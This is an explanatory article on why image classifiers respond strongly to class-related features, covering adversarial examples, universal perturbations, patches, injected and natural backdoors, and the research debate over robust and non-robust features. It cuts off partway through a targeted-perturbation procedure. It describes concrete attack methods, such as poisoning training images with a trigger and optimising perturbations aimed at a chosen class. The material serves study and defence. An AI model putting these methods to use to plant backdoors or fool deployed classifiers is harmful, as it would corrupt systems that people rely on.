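# The sensitivity of neural networks to class-related features, and its use as an attack surface

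## Class features, triggers and the kinds of attack

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Its output can depend on a small part of the picture. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare classifiers. Adding a small tennis ball to an unrelated photograph can change the prediction for the whole picture to ImageNet's "tennis ball" class. This works without tampering with the training data, because training on ordinary photographs has already tied the ball to the class strongly enough to outweigh whatever else the picture shows.

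On ordinary pictures this response is useful, since a tennis ball is good evidence for the class "tennis ball". It is also an attack surface, a point at which an outsider can act on the system, because anyone who knows which pattern the model responds to can add it to a picture to choose the output. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces attacks of this kind to 2004, when altered inputs were used to fool simple spam filters. It dates an effective method of making such inputs for neural networks to 2013, and the first trigger planted through training data to 2017.

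### From pixels to a predicted class

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in total. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales each value to between 0 and 1 and describes the network as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's outputs are called its activations, or internal features.

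The last hidden layer produces a list of features, z. A final linear step, which *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) writes out, turns z into one score for each class. These scores are the logits. For class k,

logit(k) = w(k) · z + b(k)

where w(k) is a list of weights belonging to that class, b(k) is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

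p(k) = exp(logit(k)) / [exp(logit(1)) + … + exp(logit(L))]

for L classes. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is always the one with the highest logit. Training adjusts the weights so as to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the correct class gets a low probability.

Suppose a three-class classifier produces logits of 5 for "dog", 2 for "tennis ball" and 0 for "car" on a photograph of a dog. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. If a small ball in the corner raises the tennis-ball logit by 4 and doesn't change the others, "tennis ball" rises to 73.0%, "dog" falls to 26.8% and "car" to 0.2%. The "dog" logit is still 5, so the picture contains as much evidence for a dog as before, but the prediction has changed. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 4 to every logit would not change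 the probabilities. An attacker therefore has to raise the logit of the target class (the class the attacker wants the model to output) relative to that of the leading class.

### Class-related features and sensitivity

A class-related feature is a property of the input that a model treats as evidence for a particular class, whether or not a person would. Khaddaj and colleagues formalise a feature as a function that returns 1 when an input has a given property, such as "contains cat ears", and 0 when it does not. Cat ears are part of a cat, but other features only tend to appear alongside a class. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden triggers, gives the hypothetical example of a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Schoolyards tend to have a soccer field nearby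 and military bases seldom do, so the model is likely to associate soccer fields with schoolyards and may label a base with a soccer field "schoolyard".

How strongly a feature counts is a matter of sensitivity, the amount by which a class's logit changes for a given small change in the input or in an internal feature. The simplest version works on single pixels: it is the derivative of the logit with respect to one pixel value. But a pixel is seldom a meaningful unit, and Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, therefore measured sensitivity along a direction inside the network. To find a direction for "striped", one collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations at some layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the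 direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing to the striped side, stands for stripes. Call that direction v, with length one, and call the activations for a given image a. The sensitivity of the class "zebra" to stripes is the limit, as the step ε shrinks to zero, of

[logit(zebra) at a + εv − logit(zebra) at a] / ε

A positive value means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for that image.

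At the last hidden layer, the logit is w(k) · z + b(k), so a step of size ε along v changes it by ε times w(k) · v. The sensitivity at this layer is therefore the same for every image. A direction that raises the tennis-ball logit raises it by the same amount for a dog, a car or a blank wall, and only the lead that the target class has to overcome differs between images. In earlier layers and in the pixels, the non-linear functions make the sensitivity vary from one image to the next.

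A derivative describes the effect of an infinitely small change, but adding a tennis ball to an image changes the pixels it covers by a large amount, and the slope may flatten soon after the starting point. *Best of both worlds* (2021) adds that a large value of Kim and colleagues' measure shows that the direction lines up well with the gradient, but not how much that direction contributed to the model's decision. Finding the ball's effect on a prediction requires adding the ball to the image and comparing the logits before and after.

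### Triggers and the attack success rate

A trigger is a fixed pattern or transformation that sends many different inputs to the target class. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, treat it as a function g that takes an input and returns an altered one. If f is the classifier and t the target class, g is a trigger when

f(g(x)) = t for most inputs x.

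For a pattern stamped on an image, g has an explicit form:

g(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here δ is the pattern, m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the original pixel where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. A mask that is 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere gives a sticker, and a mask of 0.2 everywhere gives a faint overlay on the whole picture. Other triggers, such as a colour filter or a word inserted into a sentence, do not fit the formula as well.

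Two further conditions exclude trivial cases from the definition. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, because a classifier that outputs "tennis ball" for everything would do so without a trigger. A person may notice the alteration, but it must not change how they classify the input. Pasting a photograph of a tennis ball over the entire picture of a dog would fail this condition, since "tennis ball" would then be the right answer. Tao and colleagues concede that a search cannot compute a person's judgement, so in practice they instead limit some measured distance between the original and the altered input.

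The attack success rate is the share of inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class when the trigger is added. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, and 100 of them belong to the target class. The attacker adds the trigger to the other 900, and the model assigns 810 of them to the target class. The attack success rate is then 810 out of 900, or 90%.

Published rates are not all calculated the same way. *Partial train and isolate, mitigate backdoor attack* (2024) removes test images of the target class, as in the example. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) defines the rate as a probability over the whole data distribution, including the target class. If the model still assigned all 100 target-class images in the example to that class, the rate would be 910 out of 1,000, or 91%. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor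 Attacks?* (2026) counts only images that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added, so that ordinary mistakes are not counted as successes. If the model had classified 800 of the 900 other images correctly, and 712 of those 800 moved to the target class, the rate would be 89%. The differences are small here, but they grow when a model has few classes or makes many errors.

Reese and colleagues distinguish global triggers, which act on inputs of every class, from class-conditional triggers, which act on only one. A class-conditional trigger might make a model misclassify one type of traffic sign as another, for example, but have no effect on other signs. Its success rate is best measured over images of the victim class alone, so a rate of 90% means that it works on a much narrower range of inputs than a global trigger with the same rate.

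### What the attacker knows and controls

NIST sorts attackers into three groups by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its architecture and weights, and can calculate how any change to the input affects any logit. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the model's answers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

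An attacker who can only query a model can still attack it effectively. Some services return probabilities or logits, which the attacker can use to estimate the effect of small changes by trial. Others return only the predicted class, but attacks exist for that case too. NIST reports that recent query-based techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a surrogate model as a stand-in for the target, develop the attack on the surrogate with full access, and then use the result against the target. Carlini and Wagner assume full access throughout, and justify this by arguing that an attacker without it can often use a surrogate.

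What an attacker can control is separate from what they know about the model. An attacker may be able to alter a deployed model's inputs, insert or change some of the training examples, choose their labels, or modify the weights directly. For example, someone who adds doctored photographs to a public dataset may know nothing about the model that a company later trains on it.

### Five kinds of attack

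The literature uses overlapping names for attacks that look alike from the outside, since each ends with an altered input and a wrong class.

| Kind | What changes | What the attacker must know or control | Does anything happen during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | One particular input, slightly | That input, and the model's weights, its answers to queries or a surrogate model | No |
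| Universal perturbation | Almost any input, slightly and always in the same way | A sample of inputs to calculate on, the weights or a surrogate, and the inputs at the time of use | No |
| Visible patch | A small region of the input, by any amount | Usually the weights or a surrogate, and a way to place the patch in the picture or the scene | Only if the patch is the trigger of an injected backdoor |
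| Injected backdoor | Any input that carries the planted trigger | Part of the training data, the training process or the weights, and the inputs at the time of use | Yes, the attacker tampers with the data or the model |
| Natural backdoor | Any input that carries the trigger | The trained model or a surrogate, a few sample inputs, and the inputs at the time of use | No tampering; ordinary training creates the response |

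An adversarial example starts from a single input x. In the targeted form that Carlini and Wagner study, the attacker looks for an input x′ close to x that the model assigns to a chosen class. Closeness is commonly measured by the number of pixels that differ, the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, or the largest change to any single value. The main training-time defence is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on correctly labelled inputs that have been perturbed to raise its loss.

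According to Park and colleagues, the only technical difference between a universal perturbation and one made for a single input is that the universal one has to work on all inputs. The attacker can compute it before seeing the picture to be altered. In its original form, it only has to cause errors of any kind. If the attacker also chooses the resulting class, the perturbation meets the definition of a trigger, and the success rate applies to it directly. There is no set rate above which a perturbation counts as universal.

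A patch replaces a few pixels completely, whereas a perturbation with a limit on the largest change per value can touch all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 picture as long as it alters each one slightly. People can see a patch, but this matters less than one might expect in physical attacks. NIST cites stickers on road signs and printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. Work on patches often assumes full access to the model, as *IPG* (2025) does to examine the hardest case for a defender. The word "patch" describes the shape of the change, not why the model responds to it. A red square may work because someone computed it for a clean model or because someone planted it as a trigger.

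An injected backdoor is one that an attacker plants in a model. In the standard illustration, which Khaddaj and colleagues use, the attacker pastes a red square onto a small fraction of the training images and labels them "dog". The trained model classifies an ordinary image of a horse correctly but outputs "dog" when the square is added to the image. The attack has to meet both conditions, because a loss of accuracy on clean images would reveal it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) sorts such attacks by the stage at which the attacker intervenes, the type of trigger and the treatment of labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the altered images carry false labels, as they would if the attacker pasted the square onto images of horses and labelled them "dog". In clean-label poisoning, the labels of the altered images still look correct to a person. This typically takes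 more altered images, according to NIST, but suits an attacker who cannot change the labels.

A planted trigger and a computed one are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Reese and colleagues distinguish them by how they arise. Training builds the response to a planted trigger into the network, while an attacker finds an adversarial example afterwards, on a model that nobody has poisoned. Their evaluation team made its test models as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable so that the two would be easier to distinguish, but the confusion still affected the programme throughout.

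The natural backdoor is a borderline case. It is a trigger that works on a model trained normally on clean data, as the tennis ball does. Tao and colleagues report finding at least one in every downloaded model they examined. They distinguish it by scope from a universal perturbation, which must be a small, imperceptible change to the input, while a natural trigger may be a visible patch or a change of style. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that process program code, distinguishes the two by origin. It describes a universal perturbation as an artificial pattern that need not mean anything, and says a natural trigger comes from a real regularity in the training data, such as a variable name that happens to occur with one label.

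That second line is hard to apply. Chen and colleagues find their triggers by trigger inversion, which in their work means searching a trained model for the trigger that most effectively sends inputs to a given class. Tao and colleagues add a penalty to their search to keep the trigger small. Chen and colleagues minimise the same kind of loss that Park and colleagues use to compute a targeted universal perturbation. A successful search does not show whether the pattern reflects a regularity in the data, so establishing that takes separate evidence from the training set.

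## Why training makes a classifier sensitive to class features

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct class. Any pattern that tends to occur with that class can help raise this probability, whether it is a cat's ears or a faint texture common in photographs of cats. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that, to a classifier, a tail or ears are no more natural than any other equally predictive feature.

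This explains why models use patterns that people ignore, but not why a small amount of such a pattern can outweigh everything else in a picture. Part of the reason is that a picture has so many pixels.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, begin with a linear classifier for two classes. It computes a score w · x + b from the picture x and outputs the positive class when the score is above zero. Adding a change η to the picture gives

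w · (x + η) + b = (w · x + b) + w · η

so the score moves by w · η. If no value may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. The score then rises by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that each value may change by 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. The average effect is then zero, and the typical effect is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. Matching the signs to the weights therefore has about 55 times the effect of choosing them at random,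 even though each value changes by the same amount in both cases.

If a picture has a score of −0.5, the two-class version of softmax gives it a 38% probability of belonging to the positive class. The aligned change raises the score to 0.46 and the probability to 61%, which flips the prediction. Random noise of the same strength typically leaves the probability at about 38%. The gap widens with resolution, because the aligned effect grows with n and the random effect only with its square root. With weights of the same size, the aligned change would shift the score of a 224 by 224 pixel picture by about 47, and the random change would shift it by about 0.12.

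The term w · η does not contain x, so the same aligned change adds 0.96 to the score of every picture, apart from small losses where a pixel is already fully dark or fully bright. Every picture with a score between −0.96 and 0 moves to the positive class, whatever it shows.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Aligned changes of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. A small multi-layer network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of test images after a single step along the signs of its gradient. Training it on randomly perturbed images hardly helped. The error rate on aligned changes was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type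 of noise. This is probably because random noise barely moves the score, as in the arithmetic above, and so gives training little to correct.

One direction can also work against many classifiers, as Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, prove. Take a training set with labels y of +1 and −1 that some linear classifier gets entirely right. Of all the classifiers that do so, one leaves the widest gap between its boundary and the nearest training images. Its weights w\* have a known form:

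w\* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, where every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0

Now let w and b belong to any other linear classifier that gets the training set right. Because the αᵢ yᵢ sum to zero, adding b inside the sum changes nothing, and

w · w\* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ (w · xᵢ + b)

The classifier labels every training image correctly, so each yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) is positive, and so is the total. Moving an image along w\* therefore raises the score of every such classifier, and a long enough step turns any negative image positive for all of them. The proof does not guarantee that the step is too small to see. Charles and colleagues extend the result to linear classifiers trained on separate samples of the same data, and to some two-layer networks. This is one reason an attack developed on a surrogate model can work on a model the attacker has never inspected.

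Linearity is not a complete explanation. Ilyas and colleagues point out that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, attribute the problem to overfitting. They argue that the boundary between classes extends beyond the region where the data lie, and can tilt so that it passes close to the data. If they are right, better training should remove most of the problem. But it will not do so if the sensitive directions carry real information about the classes, because a model that ignores them loses accuracy.

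### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues set out the second view formally, again for two classes labelled +1 and −1. A feature here is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. They define three kinds:

- A feature is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) is at least some positive number ρ. A high value of f then tends to go with the label +1, and a low value with −1.
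- A useful feature is *robust* if it stays useful when an attacker perturbs each input in the worst permitted way. The average of the minimum of y · f(x + δ), over all permitted changes δ, must be at least some positive number γ.
- A useful feature is *non-robust* if it fails the second condition for every γ of zero or more. It predicts the class on ordinary data, but a small perturbation can reverse it.

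An attacker can lower a linear feature's ρ by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Suppose a feature has a ρ of 0.5 and the 3,072 weights of the earlier example. The attacker can subtract 0.96, which leaves −0.46, so on average the feature now points to the wrong class. A second feature with the same ρ is equally good evidence on ordinary data, but it depends on only ten pixel values, with weights of 0.2. The attacker can subtract only 0.06 from it, so it remains useful at 0.44.

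In the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, the model computes a weighted sum of its features, and the loss is minus the average of the label times this sum. The slope of the loss with respect to a feature's weight is therefore minus the average of y · f(x), where y is the label and f(x) is the feature's value. This average is the feature's usefulness, so a training step increases the weight in proportion to it. The feature's robustness affects the step only if the loss includes the attacker's changes, as in adversarial training.

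### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real image collections contain useful non-robust features by building a training set in which only such features should predict the label. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. After training the network normally, they chose a target class for each training image, added a small perturbation that made the network output that class, and changed the image's label to match. For example, a photograph that a person sees as a dog might be labelled "frog", with no visible reason for the label.

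A new classifier was trained on these images alone and tested on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When the target classes had been picked at random, it classified 63.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The classifier had therefore learned features from the perturbations that also help it recognize unaltered frogs and dogs.

In a second, harder version of the test, each class always received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labelled "frog". A model could then fit the training set by learning that the visible shape of a dog means "frog", which would make it wrong on every ordinary dog. The new classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy. On a subset of ImageNet merged into nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones, against 96.6% for normal training. The ImageNet figures are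 harder to interpret because dogs account for 118 of the subset's 203 original classes, so a bias towards "dog" could raise accuracy.

The converse experiment tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated image and altered it until it produced nearly the same features as the training image in a chosen model's last hidden layer. They gave the altered image the training image's label. If the chosen model had been adversarially trained, the new images should contain mainly the robust features it relied on. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, with perturbations limited by straight-line distance.

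| Training images | Training method | No perturbation | Perturbations up to 0.25 | Perturbations up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Normal | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Matched to a normally trained model | Normal | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Matched to an adversarially trained model | Normal | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

The last two rows use the same kind of network and training method and differ only in the images. Under attack, the network kept almost none of its accuracy in one case and about half in the other, so its vulnerability is hard to attribute to the architecture or the training algorithm alone.

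### Replies to the experiment

Small perturbations can also carry faint traces of robust features, and a model might learn from those. Goh (2019) measured how much this contributes in *Robust Feature Leakage*. With random target labels, a robust feature such as overall colour starts out unrelated to the new label, so even a slight push towards the target class creates a correlation. Goh trained a classifier on only ten linear features taken from a robust model. Using the randomly relabelled images, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, well above chance. This is a lower bound, since more complex robust features could leak more. Using the fixed wrong labels, it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance. The 43.7% accuracy obtained with fixed labels is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher 63.3% obtained with random labels.

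A different objection is that some perturbations carry no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that would fool one CIFAR-10 classifier but not ten others trained on the same task from different random starting points. All were ResNet-18s, an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50. The search succeeded on 99.3% of images, but only 1.7% of the changes fooled a newly trained network, compared with 82.5% of ordinary perturbations. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, always giving each class the same wrong label. A model trained on ordinary perturbations classified 33.2% of normal test images correctly. A model trained on the new perturbations classified only 2.8% correctly and gave 70.8% the wrong label that their class had received in training. It had learned from the visible content of the images because the perturbations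 contained no useful features.

Nakkiran also built a data set in which every sensible feature is robust. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 images was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted almost all the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 per pixel could fool it. In this case overfitting did create the vulnerability, as Tanay and Griffin had proposed for the general case.

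Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept both results. They say they never meant that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature or that the data are the only cause, and they promise to make this explicit in their paper. They claim that fixing flaws in models will not be enough while the data contain useful non-robust features. They also note that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer to other models and that a new model does not learn from them, as one would expect if perturbations transfer because models have learned the same features. Similarly, the original paper compared five architectures and found that those that learned best from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the ResNet-50. The kind of perturbation also matters. In the same relabelling test, Park and colleagues got 23.2% from universal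 perturbations and 74.5% from ordinary ones.

The broadest objection is to the word "useful". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) observe that a meaningless backdoor pattern also predicts its label during training, so predicting labels is a weak test of whether a feature carries information about the picture. They tested whether non-robust features help a network that learns without labels. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of one picture; masked-image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden parts; and diffusion, which trains it to remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's features and compared its accuracy with that from natural images under the same method. On CIFAR-10, robust images gave at least 79.1% of the natural-image accuracy under every method.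 Non-robust images gave as little as 30.7%, although they worked well in ordinary training with labels.

Likewise, non-robust images made from a contrastive model gave 60.02% accuracy when Li and colleagues used them for contrastive learning, but only 18.71% in training with labels. They conclude that these features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also used a stronger set of attacks to retest classifiers trained normally on images that were supposed to contain only robust features. With changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, these classifiers kept between 4.27% and 12.76% accuracy, depending on the random alterations applied to the images during training. The gains in the table above therefore hold for a particular measure of distance and a particular attack.

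Whether a shortcut counts as a "real" feature is partly a matter of definition. It makes little difference to an attacker, because a classifier trained with labels responds to the shortcut either way. But Li and colleagues' results limit how far the explanation applies, because the usefulness of a non-robust feature depends on the training objective as well as the data set. A network trained differently on the same pictures may be sensitive to other patterns.

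### Class directions in a trained network

The relabelling experiment shows that perturbations contain information about classes, but not how the network responds to that information. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) measured how the boundaries between classes curve, and used this to find directions in pixel space that belong to particular classes. A direction is a fixed pattern of pixel changes that can be added to a picture in any amount s.

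To find the directions for "frog", they took each image that the network assigned to another class and moved it to the nearest point on the boundary with "frog", where the two classes' logits are equal. They then calculated the Hessian of the difference between the logits, the table of second derivatives that describes how the difference curves in every direction. They averaged the Hessians over all the images and extracted the eigenvectors, the directions in which the average curvature acts independently. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue κ, which measures the curvature in that direction.

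A simplified case shows why curvature matters. Suppose "frog" trails the leading class by m, and the difference between the logits follows a parabola along the chosen direction:

logit(frog) − logit(leading class) ≈ −m + ½κs²

The "frog" score overtakes when the step s reaches √(2m/κ), where m is the deficit and κ is the curvature. With a deficit of 2, the step must be 10 if κ is 0.04 and 20 if κ is 0.01. If κ is close to zero, no reasonable step is enough, and if it is negative, moving in that direction takes images out of the class. Networks made of linear pieces have no curvature in the strict sense, so Jetley and colleagues estimated it from differences between gradients at nearby points, which in effect smooths the boundary.

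In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the "frog" direction with positive curvature looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes. Adding it to a picture of a deer, or of almost anything else, changes the prediction to "frog". A second direction, with negative curvature, changes the prediction for frog pictures to other classes, though neither direction looks like a frog or any part of one.

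When Jetley and colleagues plotted the frog logit against s for many test images, the curves had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. The logit is therefore roughly a sum of two parts:

logit(frog) ≈ G(amount of the pattern) + H(everything else in the picture)

In a linear classifier this separation is exact, which is why an aligned change adds 0.96 to every score. It also holds approximately here, in a network with many non-linear layers. Unlike the linear model, the network usually responds the same way whether one adds or subtracts the pattern. Jetley and colleagues suggest that this comes from natural images, in which a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky have the same label but opposite contrast. Networks trained on handwritten digits, where the contrast always runs in the same direction, may not show this symmetry.

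### Do accuracy and vulnerability share directions?

If the network relies on these directions for ordinary classification, it should still classify images correctly when they contain little else. Jetley and colleagues tested this by projection, which keeps the part of each image that lies along a chosen set of directions and discards the rest. A relatively small number of the most strongly curved directions for each class was often enough to recover much of the network's accuracy, and the sign of the curvature made little difference. The flattest directions contributed far less. The researchers then applied the same projections to perturbations from several standard attacks. The perturbations kept most of their length when projected onto the sets of directions that preserved accuracy.

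A third test confined an attack to one set of directions at a time. The attack needed only small changes when those directions were useful for classification and much larger ones when they were not. Discarding directions is therefore a poor defence. For example, shrinking ImageNet pictures from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, an early image network, from 57.75% to 48.10%. It also reduced the success rate of the original perturbations from 100% to 41.65%, but making them ten times larger raised the rate to 88.30%, and they were still small compared with the pictures.

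Jetley and colleagues conclude from these results that networks are most vulnerable along the same directions that give them their accuracy. Part of this is true almost by definition, because if moving along a direction leaves every logit unchanged, neither an attack nor a natural difference between pictures can change the prediction along it. The claim that the strongest responses help on new images needs evidence, and the results seem to support it. Accuracy on training and test images was almost identical along the most sensitive directions, and a gap appeared only along the weaker ones. If overfitting were the main source of the vulnerability, one would expect the gap to appear along the most sensitive directions.

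Projection keeps many directions, though, so it can show that a set of directions contains useful information, but not that every direction in the set does. Nakkiran's perturbations are a counterexample to the strict version of the claim. They change a network's prediction almost every time, so they must use directions the network responds to, yet a new network learns nothing about the classes from them. The claim describes what standard attacks tend to find, but it does not hold for every perturbation that works.

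Later work supports this weaker version by changing the data and observing the effect on the network. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, generated inputs with 100 dimensions in which a single direction determined the label and the rest was noise. They trained a network with ten hidden layers and measured how far an input had to move to change class. The median distance was 2.50 along the informative direction and 12.36 when the change had to avoid that direction.

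With photographs, nobody knows in advance which directions are informative, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided each image into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was much easier to fool with low-frequency changes than with high-frequency ones. When they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained again, the sensitivity largely moved to the high frequencies, which now held the information that had been in the low ones. On CIFAR-10, a 121-layer network was about equally sensitive across all frequencies. When they removed the fine detail from the training images, the network stopped responding to changes in fine detail but still classified about 90% of test images correctly.

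These interventions are stronger evidence than the projections because they show that the position of class information in the data helps determine where a network is sensitive. The training method also matters. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same architecture trained by different methods. All of these results come from image classifiers of 2018 to 2023, most of them small, so the amount of sensitivity in larger or differently trained models needs to be measured separately. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds superposition as a possible cause inside the network. In superposition, a representation stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

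## One perturbation that moves every image into a class

If a network responds to a class pattern in much the same way whatever else the picture shows, a single perturbation should be able to change its prediction for most pictures. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed this for six networks trained on ImageNet. The method looks for a change v, limited in size, such that the network gives x + v a different class from x for most images x. It goes through a set of images one by one, skipping any whose prediction the current v already changes. For each of the others, it computes the smallest extra change that takes the altered image across a class boundary, adds this to v, and shrinks v back to the size limit. It stops when the fooling rate, the share of images in the set whose prediction v changes, is high enough.

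Each perturbation was computed from 10,000 training images and could change each pixel value by at most 10 steps on the 256-level scale. On 50,000 other images, the fooling rates ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19, a 19-layer network, to 93.7% for the smaller VGG-F. Even a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per ImageNet class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

Random perturbations are much weaker. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of images, and a random one of the same Euclidean length on 10%. To find out why, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest change that takes each image to its nearest decision boundary. In a two-class linear classifier, all these changes lie along one line. In CaffeNet they varied, but most lay close to a small set of directions. A random perturbation built from only the 100 most important of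 these directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images. The boundaries near unrelated images therefore have similar orientations, and one change can cross many of them.

### Dominant labels

The procedure does not target a particular class, yet the fooled images were concentrated in some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from one class to another whenever the perturbation moved most images of the first to the second. The arrows formed separate groups, and within each group most of them led to the same label. The researchers called these labels "dominant" and hypothesized that they occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

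Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) measured how strong this dominance can be in *FG-UAP*. Their objective makes the altered image's features in the last hidden layer point in as different a direction as possible from the original's, and it does not name a class either. The table gives the share of altered images assigned to the most common class and to the three most common classes together. Each class has a share of about 0.1% on unaltered images.

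| Network | Most common class | Three most common classes |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 35.18% | 53.66% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.15% | 83.71% |
| VGG-16 | 93.32% | 95.43% |
| VGG-19 | 93.45% | 94.28% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.24% | 82.77% |
| ResNet-152 | 86.42% | 91.51% |
| DeiT-Ti | 78.10% | 81.95% |
| DeiT-S | 63.79% | 72.40% |
| DeiT-B | 79.32% | 80.44% |

The last three are vision transformers, which divide a picture into tiles and relate the tiles to each other instead of scanning the picture with local filters. In all nine networks, the most common class was the one the network assigned to the perturbation by itself. For GoogLeNet and both VGG networks, this class was "brain coral". An attacker can also choose other classes. When Ye and colleagues chose the target class on VGG-16, perturbations aimed at brain coral moved 93.73% of images into that class, and those aimed at ten other classes moved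 between 72.67% and 83.67%.

They attribute the effect to neural collapse, which appears in the last phase of training. The features of images from one class move towards the average for that class, until two different photographs of a dog produce almost the same list of numbers in the last hidden layer. A change that shifts the features of one photograph should then shift those of the other. Consistent with this, cutting the set used to compute the perturbation from 50,000 images to 1,000, one for each class, lowered the fooling rate by less than one percentage point on all six convolutional networks.

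But collapse within classes does not explain why a change that moves images of dogs also moves images of cars. In another test, Ye and colleagues needed only 32 images (with random rotations and flips) to reach fooling rates of 87.9% to 97.2%. Those images can represent at most 32 of the 1,000 classes, so the perturbation must exploit something that the classes share, as the common boundary directions suggest. Ye and colleagues also report that the collapse is stronger after the perturbation, but this is weaker evidence because they grouped the altered images by predicted class, and images with the same prediction tend to have similar features anyway.

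### Aiming at a chosen class

To reach a chosen class t, Park and colleagues minimise the average loss towards t:

minimise over δ: average over images x of loss(x + δ, t), with the size of δ at most ε

The loss is the cross-entropy, computed as if t were the correct label for every image. The search repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current δ to each.
2. For each image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
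3. Average these gradients and move δ a short way in the opposite direction.
4. If δ is now too large, project it back to the nearest permitted perturbation.

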